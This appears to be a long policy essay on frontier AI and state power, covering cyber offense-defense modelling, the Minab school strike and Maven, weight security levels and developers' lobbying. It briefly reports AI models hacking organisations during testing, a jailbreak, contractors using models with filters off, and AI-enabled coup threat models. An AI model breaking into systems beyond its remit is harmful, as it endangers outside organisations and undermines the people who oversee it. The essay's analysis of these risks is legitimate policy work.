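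Mazarr's gravest worry is that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and start a war by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger. In their view, states would plan sabotage anyway, and agreed red lines and inspections would make them less likely to misjudge each other. This defence is reasonable, but it relies mostly on inspections rather than the threat of sabotage, and the United States and China would have to agree to those inspections while each was preparing to sabotage the other. Hendrycks and Khoja also liken MAIM to the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but five months after they made that comparison, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

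Two RAND proposals rely on resilience instead. Mazarr expects progress to come in many uneven steps, so that no single moment lets one country take control. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, disperse and protect their data centres, and prepare society for smaller disasters. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes reducing what a first strike could achieve. Both proposals are almost the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. If Mazarr is wrong and one country leaps ahead, its well-protected data centres will make it harder to stop.

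### Why hacking has rarely decided conflicts

Political scientists were sceptical about cyber war long before frontier models existed. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid argued that an act of war is violent, serves as a means to an end and has a political purpose. He found no cyberattack that met all three conditions. The recorded attacks were forms of sabotage, espionage or subversion, which states had practised for centuries.

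Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that a cyberattack usually does temporary harm, which the victim repairs. To gain something permanent, such as territory, the attacker generally needs soldiers ready to exploit the confusion. Hacking is also awkward for making threats, because a government that explains how it could switch off a rival's power stations tells the rival what to fix.

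*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Jon Lindsay, 2013) examines the most famous case. Stuxnet was a malicious program, reportedly American and Israeli, that changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until many of them broke. Building it took years of work, detailed intelligence about the plant and equipment on which to rehearse. Lindsay concluded that it still only modestly delayed Iranian enrichment. Stuxnet is also the nearest thing to a precedent for MAIM, since one state used code to sabotage another's strategic programme, delaying it but not ending it.

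Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits Gartzke's account. In February 2022, about an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Russia timed the attack well and combined it with a large army, in line with Gartzke's theory. But Ukrainian forces had other ways to communicate, and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv.

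Frontier models have weakened some of these sceptical premises. Lindsay's point about scarce expertise is now the weakest, because models can write exploits for people with no security training. Gartzke's point about threats is also weaker, because a state that can quickly replace an exploit loses less by revealing one, and the demonstration may persuade a rival that it has more. But an attacker still needs to know how a particular plant works and to stay hidden in its network until it is time to strike. And Gartzke's main question, how temporary damage becomes a lasting gain, has little to do with how easy exploits are to produce.

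The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI had so far mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. Reported attacks had become more frequent, but better detection could also explain the increase.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is unlikely to shift power suddenly. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed societies over decades because people and institutions had to reorganise around them. They also argue that a model's ability in a laboratory is different from power over the world. The backlog of unpatched software supports their view that institutions change slowly, but this slowness could also make attackers more dangerous, at least for a while. A criminal group can adopt a new model in an afternoon, while a hospital may need months to test and install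 an update.

### How better searching changes the balance

Strategists use the term "offense-defense balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that the term can refer to what each side spends, how much damage results or how difficult the work is. The example below measures only the flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. All its numbers are illustrative.

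Suppose a system has *N* = 100 flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *a*, and defenders find each one with probability *d*. The two searches are independent, and defenders immediately fix whatever they find. On average, attackers then find *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws that defenders miss.

| Situation | *a* | *d* | Flaws only attackers hold, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
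| Both sides find half the flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9 per cent |
| Both sides find nearly all of them | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.75 | about 99 per cent |
| Defenders have the better model | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.5 | about 92 per cent |
| Attackers have the better model | 0.95 | 0.5 | 47.5 | over 99.9 per cent |

If both sides get better at finding flaws at the same rate, attackers gain at first but later lose ground. When each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, 9 per cent are known only to attackers. That share rises to 25 per cent when each side finds half, then falls to 4.75 per cent when each finds 95 per cent. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds a similar pattern in simple but more general models of invasions and cyberattacks, where growing investment by both sides favours offense at low levels and defense at high ones. A frontier model that makes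 searching cheaper acts much like a large rise in investment, so it could eventually favour defenders even if it helps both sides equally.

If an attacker needs only one flaw, the eventual benefit to defenders is a long way off. With 4.75 flaws remaining on average, the chance that at least one remains is about 99 per cent. Both sides would have to find more than 99.3 per cent of the flaws before that chance dropped below half. This also affects the decisive-advantage argument. In the third row, the weaker side finds only half the flaws in the stronger side's system, yet has a 92 per cent chance of having found at least one that the defenders missed. It may not achieve much with one flaw, but a country with the best AI could not assume that its rivals were unable to hit back.

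The example also assumes, optimistically, that defenders fix every flaw they find. If 30 per cent of the machines running the software never receive patches, those machines remain exposed to all 95 flaws that attackers have found. The average number of usable flaws per machine then rises from 4.75 to about 32 (0.7 × 4.75 + 0.3 × 95). Even this average understates the danger to the unpatched machines, because attackers can choose to target them.

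*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the same reservation to Garfinkel and Dafoe's result: defenders benefit from cheaper security tools only if they invest in them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company's network mathematically and adds two further problems. New software keeps bringing new flaws, and repair teams prioritize less well when reports arrive faster than they can handle them. In the simulation, faster discovery protected the company only if the company also had enough repair capacity and fewer connections through which a break-in could spread.

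Some evidence now comes from real firms. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

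The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk interprets this as defenders getting to flaws before attackers did, which is plausible. But these firms are among the companies best able to repair their software, so the result may not apply to a small hospital or a volunteer-run project.

### The "defender's window"

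OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary chance to get ahead. Its president, Greg Brockman, explained the idea in *The Defender's Window*, an essay he wrote in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Earlier that year, OpenAI had begun giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Other companies had since released open-weight models that were only a few months behind, so attackers would soon have similar tools. Brockman used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol to check his own website. It found 13 security problems in about 15 minutes and spent roughly an hour fixing them.

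In the illustrative example, while defenders have the better model, attackers know of 2.5 flaws that defenders have missed. If attackers then catch up, that number rises to 4.75. If defenders had never used the better model and still found only half the flaws, attackers who caught up would know of 47.5 that defenders had missed. A repaired flaw usually stays repaired, so a few months of access can do lasting good even after the lead disappears.

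That makes the idea more believable than a claim that defenders will stay ahead permanently. Brockman does hope for a more lasting advantage, from models that write safer code and prove mathematically that programs are secure. He is recommending products his company sells, though he also tells readers to consider competitors' tools. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an automated "Defense Factory" that continuously finds, checks and fixes flaws. A small organisation with no security staff would struggle to build one.

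The window is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a decisive lead. If open-weight models follow the frontier by a few months, defenders must hurry, but no state gets years of unmatched hacking ability in which to subdue its rivals. The window and a decisive lead could both exist only if something like an intelligence recursion turned a few months' head start into a huge gap in ability.

### Targeting at speed in Iran

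The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the clearest test so far of AI on a battlefield. The US military used Maven, a Palantir software system that helps officers turn intelligence into targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work in parallel, but the rate suggests how much checking the military would have to do. It also counts against the view that large institutions always adopt AI slowly.

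Such speed can be a military advantage, especially against mobile launchers. But we cannot tell from the number of targets struck whether they were the right ones, or whether losing them made Iran's government more willing to accept American terms. The count measures what the attacker did, while a war's outcome also depends on what the other side can still do and is prepared to endure. We also cannot tell from the count how much AI contributed, since the strikes also needed aircraft, missiles and years of collected intelligence.

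On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports the investigation's findings, but its headline overstates AI's role. Besides over-reliance on AI, the officials blamed old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts.

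The part AI played is still in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, the system could still have contributed, because an officer who trusts a recommendation and has little time may approve it without finding the mistake. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer recognized a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike.

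An independent investigation began in March, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Until it does, outsiders can't say how much of the error came from Maven and how much from the old intelligence people gave it. A faster system doesn't correct outdated records, and it gives officers less time to notice them. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

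## Why do governments claim control, and how do developers answer?

Palantir owns the targeting system that the US military used in Iran, and Anthropic owns the model that took over AISI's simulated company network. A government that counts AI as a source of power therefore depends on products it doesn't own. People who want more state control argue that only an accountable government should command force, and that an army can't wait for a supplier's permission. They add that the harm falls on outsiders when criminals attack with a company's model, and that companies can't protect their weights from foreign spies. Developers and other critics reply to each argument and also raise their own objections, the most serious being that state control would put too much power in one place.

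### Who should command a means of force?

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute wrote Open Forum's *Gods and demons* days after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic over its limits on military use. He argues that a democratic state has a legitimacy no company can have, because it exists to serve all its people and has to answer to them. Companies, in his account, exist to sell products and earn returns for investors, within rules that governments set. He also doubts that competition will keep AI companies in check. Like Cotra, he fears that self-improving AI could put one company far ahead, and he thinks even a handful of dominant firms would hold too much power.

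Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded sympathetic that week. He called for a debate on whether an elected government or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. He also wrote that it might be better to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work) as a government project. OpenAI had just signed a defence contract, and Wroe expected some people to be cynical about the posts.

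Critics reply that governments abuse force and surveillance too, often where voters can't see. The NSA secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years. A leak revealed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. A company may also decline to sell without taking command, just as a doctor may refuse to attend an execution without taking over the courts.

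That comparison is weaker after the sale. A supplier that keeps a say over particular missions shares in command without having been elected. Wroe thinks the Pentagon's view that companies should build the technology and leave its use to the military is defensible for now, provided the military is subject to civilian democratic oversight.

The legitimacy argument is strongest for decisions about the use of force, such as whom to attack and under what law. It is a much weaker reason for a government to own the developer or to decide whether a hospital may use a new model. The argument also depends on oversight that works. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on the Minab strike nine months later, and a delay that long weakens the government's claim to be the accountable party.

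### Depending on a supplier

A manufacturer has no say in how a missile is used once it has been delivered, but a developer keeps control of a model that runs on its own servers. It can cut off access, tighten the safeguards or retire the version that officers have trained with. Even an upgrade can cause problems, since two versions of Mythos Preview with the same name performed very differently in AISI's tests. A military planner could reasonably refuse to build an operation around a model that another organisation can change overnight.

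When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026, it could buy from another developer. OpenAI signed its contract within days, while claiming, as Wroe notes, the same safeguards that the Pentagon had just rejected. As long as several US companies are within months of one another in AI capability, none of them has much power to block government use.

Switching suppliers would be harder if one company were far ahead, or if the armed forces had already built a model into classified systems and were in the middle of a war. A careful buyer can prepare for both by asking for a copy of the weights on its own network and long notice before any change, and by testing a second supplier's model in advance. These measures cost money, but they shift only some custody to the state and don't change who controls release or who owns the model.

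Contracts can't help the government if every capable company refuses the same use. The government would then have to ask the legislature for the power to compel them, and defend the use in public. That is slow, but the delay seems reasonable before overriding a whole industry, unless the country is under attack.

Foreign governments have the same problem with Washington. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that this showed other countries how easily the United States could withhold its AI, and that some may turn to Chinese models. More US government control makes the Pentagon's supply more certain, but it also makes American companies less reliable suppliers for customers abroad.

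### Who pays for an attack?

When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, though the developer may lose some reputation. Economists call such harm to others an externality, and it leaves the developer with too little reason to prevent these attacks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year and prevents $400 million of damage to other people. If the developer would otherwise bear only $10 million of that damage, installing the safeguard leaves it $40 million worse off, even though society is $350 million better off. The developer breaks even only if it expects to bear at least an eighth of the damage, or $50 million.

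Frontier AI has harmed people outside the companies that build it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no such operations on Fable or Mythos, which have stricter safeguards. It summarized the trend as "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced agents in their operations. Models can also affect outsiders during testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, a government body, all disclosed such incidents in the summer of 2026, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* and Anthropic's *Improving our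 alignment and security efforts* (2026).

None of this requires the state to run the company. Governments inspect chemical plants and make the firms pay for spills without taking them over. Liability, a legal duty to pay for the harm, would raise the developer's share of the cost, and regulation could require the safeguard directly.

Liability alone probably isn't enough. Investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used, and a court may blame the attacker rather than the toolmaker. A start-up also can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Voluntary promises have a poor record as a substitute. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development when it neared certain danger points.

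Developers have partly accepted the argument from harm to others. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) recommends defining "catastrophic risk" to include a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's conduct will contribute to significant death, injury or damage. The framework also counts the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. The argument therefore supports binding rules. It could even justify a power to stop a release, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after the damage starts, but it doesn't justify letting officials direct the company's work.

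### How secure are the companies?

Developers have conceded most on the security argument. Someone who stole a model's weights would escape the developer's monitoring and some of its safeguards, but would still need chips and would have to know or work out the model's architecture (how its parts connect).

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the standard scale for this problem. Each level describes the security a company would need against a certain class of attacker. The third column gives RAND's rough upper limit for a single operation.

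| Level | Attackers it should stop | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
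| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 leading experts, several years, $1 billion |

An attacker at level 5 can thus spend a thousand times as much as one at level 3. RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. Some are routine, such as guessing a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others include bribing an employee, planting a job candidate and breaking in with guns. The experts estimated which attackers could use which method, and RAND then worked out the defences needed at each level. The experts agreed far more about amateurs and criminals than about states, so levels 4 and 5 are less certain than they look in the table.

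A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a copy leaving the company should be noticeable. But customers need to use the model over the internet, which prevents the company from keeping it on disconnected computers. Some researchers have also kept weights on their own computers and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at level 3. By this account, the companies could keep out most criminals but not a determined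 Chinese intelligence operation.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report. An outside review might well miss defences that a company keeps secret, so there is some reason to doubt the exact rating.

The broader conclusion doesn't depend on it, because Anthropic had already said much the same. In its August risk report, the company said its security could not handle sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days. It added that no frontier developer met that standard. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits Anthropic to improve its preparedness in security and other areas "quickly and dramatically".

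### Four breaches and an unpublished discovery

Several incidents in 2026 give a more concrete picture, although none is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights.

- In April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed it within hours of an outside tip.
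- In September, news broke that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, had got into OpenAI with the help of Claude, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*.
- In October, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details. The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-hunting programme. Cathedral said it had followed research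 standards.
- On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer later pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November.

These cases can't show that a spy could steal a model, because business systems aren't where model weights are stored, and companies invite bug hunters to find flaws before criminals do. But they suggest that small teams can get further into these companies than one would like, and that contractors and outside software are weak points. The lack of a known theft isn't very comforting either, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

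If a court finds that the engineer planted the alleged recorder, the case will be an example of a loss that guarding the weights wouldn't prevent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind models, such as training methods and design choices. Some of it can leak through a short conversation or a visitor's glimpse of a screen. RAND lists 44 ways to steal it and proposes another five levels of protection. In the long run, this know-how could be worth more than a stolen model because it helps the thief build the next one.

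On December 2, the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to some cryptographic systems. US officials said there was no immediate or widespread danger, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). But foreign agencies already store encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and stealing one of these discoveries could let them do so years sooner.

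### Who should pay for better locks?

Rosen says that better security would require the companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive material. Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures would also slow the work. A company that adopted them alone might fall behind a rival that didn't, but a requirement would at least apply to every company. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

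The companies also lack classified threat assessments and specialised expertise that only a government has, and Rosen wants officials to share these with them. The companies are already gaining some of that expertise by hiring from US intelligence agencies, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think-tank, proposes a national programme to reach level 5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* provides a first draft of the technical requirements.

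All these proposals leave the companies in charge of their models. The state would set minimum security standards and help the companies meet them. Supporters of state custody have to show that a government would guard the weights better than a company under strict rules, and governments' record with their own cyberweapons makes that somewhat harder to show.

### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It let an attacker run programs on another machine across a network without a password. Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg reported in the Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, and that it told the company only after learning the tool had been stolen. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow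 Brokers put EternalBlue online for anyone to download.

The first disaster came in May, when WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and staff had to cancel thousands of appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

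NotPetya followed in June. The attackers, whom the United States and Britain later identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread inside company networks using two NSA exploits, EternalBlue and a related one, and passwords it collected along the way. It demanded a ransom, but paying didn't bring the files back. The damage reached firms far from Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk, and the White House estimated the total at $10 billion.

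The CIA also had a leak that spring, when WikiLeaks began publishing a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, later received a 40-year prison sentence for that leak and other crimes. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

A government can also fail to keep a weapon secure, and its failure can seriously harm people who had no part in making the weapon. But that doesn't show that companies are just as safe, because the public record for both includes the failures and hardly any of the successes. A spy agency that loses a tool to a foreign service may have stopped a hundred other attempts that would have succeeded against a company at level 3.

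A leaked model would also be harder to defend against than a leaked exploit. Microsoft's patch, released two months before WannaCry struck, protected every computer that had it installed, but no patch would protect against a stolen model that can look for new flaws. This strengthens the case for high security under any owner, and it makes the quality of that security more important than whether a company or an agency provides it.

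Even perfect security would delay rivals for only a limited time. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). A spy who failed to steal Mythos Preview in April could download a comparable model five months later. Protecting weights therefore makes the most sense for the newest models and for any that are well ahead of the rest.

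### Too much power in one place

Governments already command armies, police and courts. Opponents of state control fear what a government might do if it also had the best AI and no company could refuse it. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or clerks have sometimes refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could take over enough of their work for a small group to seize power without them. The argument applies to both heads of state and company leaders.

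Mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, are concrete examples of the worry. If the state had owned the model, no outside developer could have refused an official who wanted either. Employees could still have resigned or talked to a newspaper, at some risk to themselves.

Defenders of state control answer that power is already concentrated in a few companies with unelected leaders. Limits on access can make that worse, and the Stimson Center complains that they strengthen both the large closed-model developers and the agencies. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online essay from March 2025, argues on safety grounds that fewer independent projects mean fewer chances for reckless or malicious use. It adds that governments are typically more patient than companies.

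The same essay also warns that control could end up with bad leaders, and that a race between companies could become a race between governments that have fought each other before. Its author is unsure whether state control would be good overall, and that uncertainty seems reasonable. Having fewer actors reduces the chance that any one of them does something terrible, but it also removes those who might have prevented or reversed it.

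Companies are powerful too, but that doesn't remove the objection. At present a company can refuse the government, and the government can regulate the company. Merging them would end both checks. The objection is strongest against an arrangement in which the same officials hold the model weights, choose the uses and keep both secret. It is very weak against a duty to report, or against the independent oversight that *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) recommends.

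Informal control deserves some of the suspicion people reserve for nationalisation. The March 2025 essay describes a scenario in which two officials visit each leading company and politely ask to follow its progress, mentioning that nobody wants a circus with Congress or the president. The company would understand that it had better cooperate, even though no law had changed and no court or newspaper would have anything to examine.

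### Punishing a disfavoured company

A government that can restrict dangerous models can use the same power to punish their developers. The Stimson Center notes that, in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled publicly before the June restriction that led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos from everyone. The government had a possible safety reason, since Amazon had reported a jailbreak. But Stimson objects that outsiders can't easily tell a safety measure from a reprisal when the same officials have reasons for both.

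An official could reply that every licensing system carries this risk. Governments license banks and medicines, and few people would abolish those licences because a minister might abuse them. A bank is protected because it can read the rules beforehand, demand written reasons and go to court.

This reply is good in general, but it describes the United States in 2026 poorly. The threshold is classified and the testing framework was still unpublished in September, so an accused company would struggle to show that officials had treated it differently from a rival. The objection would be much weaker if the government published its criteria, or at least let an independent body see them.

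Fear of punishment could also make companies less candid. Anthropic told the public how dangerous Mythos was, and that danger then became a reason to restrict it. Another developer might test less or publish less of what it finds. Mandatory tests would help because developers could no longer choose to stay silent.

### Talent and speed

State control might also drive away the people who build the models. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system later used in Iran, and Google let the contract lapse. Frontier developers pay their best researchers millions, which the civil service can't match. Security clearances would exclude many others. MacroPolo, a think-tank, counted authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 per cent of the top researchers at US institutions had taken their first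 degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States.

Supporters of a larger state role answer that the government can hire through contractors and pay market rates, as it does at its nuclear weapons laboratories. They add that some people want to serve their country, and that the movement of staff from intelligence agencies to AI companies shows the two cultures can mix. They also argue that speed is worth less than it seems if a rival can steal a model's weights and benefit from the developer's research.

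How far security slows the work depends on what it protects. RAND observes that most people who use a model's weights never need to read or copy the whole file. A company can secure the files and give its researchers only a restricted connection to the model. Protecting every idea, conversation and experiment would be far more disruptive, especially for a workforce with so many foreign nationals. The talent objection is therefore persuasive against turning developers into government laboratories, but much less so against strictly guarding finished weights.

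### Fewer tools for defenders

Every limit on who may use a model also keeps it from some defenders. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos in June, honest users lost access too. A hospital or volunteer software project is less likely than a large bank to be approved to use a restricted model. In August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that hospitals and other organisations had limited time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

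The Stimson Center would put resilience first, through faster patching and better intrusion detection, and would keep open models available. It accepts that holding Mythos back for a while may have been right, but expects open models to match it soon anyway. It also notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million in 2027 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American organisations defend themselves. Restricting the tools while cutting that help would leave small defenders with less of both.

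The state's best reply is that a staged release can serve defenders better than a general release, which gives attackers access on the same day as defenders. Mosk's findings on Project Glasswing give this some support, at least for large technology firms. A government might also choose the early users more fairly than a company does, by including water utilities and rural hospitals that will never be important customers. It would need a budget and staff to help them.

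EternalBlue raises a harder problem, because the NSA both attacks foreign networks and protects American ones. For five years the NSA kept the Windows flaw behind it secret for its own use, which left every Windows user exposed. Under the US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies weigh whether to tell the manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret. Officials in control of the best flaw-finding model would face that choice thousands of times a year. A rule requiring them to report almost every flaw would answer most of the defenders' objection, but the NSA would lose some of the tools that made control attractive.

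## Can developers call AI a strategic technology and still ask for light regulation?

Much of the case for state control comes from the developers themselves. For years the heads of leading AI companies have told governments that AI will decide which countries are powerful. Anyone who believes them can build a short argument on it:

1. AI will decide national power.
2. Whatever decides national power belongs under public authority.
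3. So AI belongs under public authority.

Many developers call AI a strategic technology but resist the conclusion that it should be under public authority. The reasoning is valid, so they have to say what is wrong with the premise that strategic technologies should be under public authority, or explain what they take "public authority" to mean. The premise is hard to deny if the term means law, as with airlines, which private companies run under rules that inspectors and courts enforce. If it means command, as in an army, where officials decide what happens each day, ordinary practice contradicts the premise, because private companies pump oil, forge steel and build fighter jets.

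### OpenAI's change of mind

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that government intervention would be "critical" to reducing the risks of increasingly powerful models. He proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful models, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Several senators supported a new federal agency, and the law firm Pillsbury noted calls at the hearing for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

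In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the Trump administration's request for advice on a national AI Action Plan. In the submission, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, described a race against a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and warned that a patchwork of rules would slow companies down.

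Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he wrote that an American-led version of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one, and that "infrastructure is destiny". He did not mention licences. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarised this as a rejection of any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. That slightly overstates Altman's position, because Cruz's question was loaded and Altman told another senator minutes later that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good". But a licence is a form of prior approval, so Altman had still reversed his position. He said he had learned more about how the world works and had become more afraid of policy going too far. He was also speaking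 to a different audience. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly, and the committee's chairman wanted the government to stay out of the way. The record fits either explanation, but it does show that Altman asked for less public control while OpenAI was increasingly describing AI as a contest between states.

### What the two companies wanted from Washington

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies. He summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in it, partly by keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. In its submission on the Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) predicted that such systems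 could arrive by late 2026 or 2027 and asked the administration to treat them as a "critical national asset".

The two companies agreed about the stakes but wanted different things in 2025:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Voluntary, with relief from state laws as a reward | Build up the government's ability to test, then require tests if there is evidence of critical risks |
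| State laws | Congress should override those on frontier-model security | Supported transparency laws in California and New York |
| Chip exports | Bar China, but remove limits on sales to more friendly countries | Close gaps in the rules on China, allow fewer unlicensed orders elsewhere, pay for enforcement |
| Energy | Public policies to speed up construction and modernise the grid | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
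| Government's own use of AI | Adopt it at the pace of the private sector | Look for a use in every task where federal staff handle text, images, audio or video |

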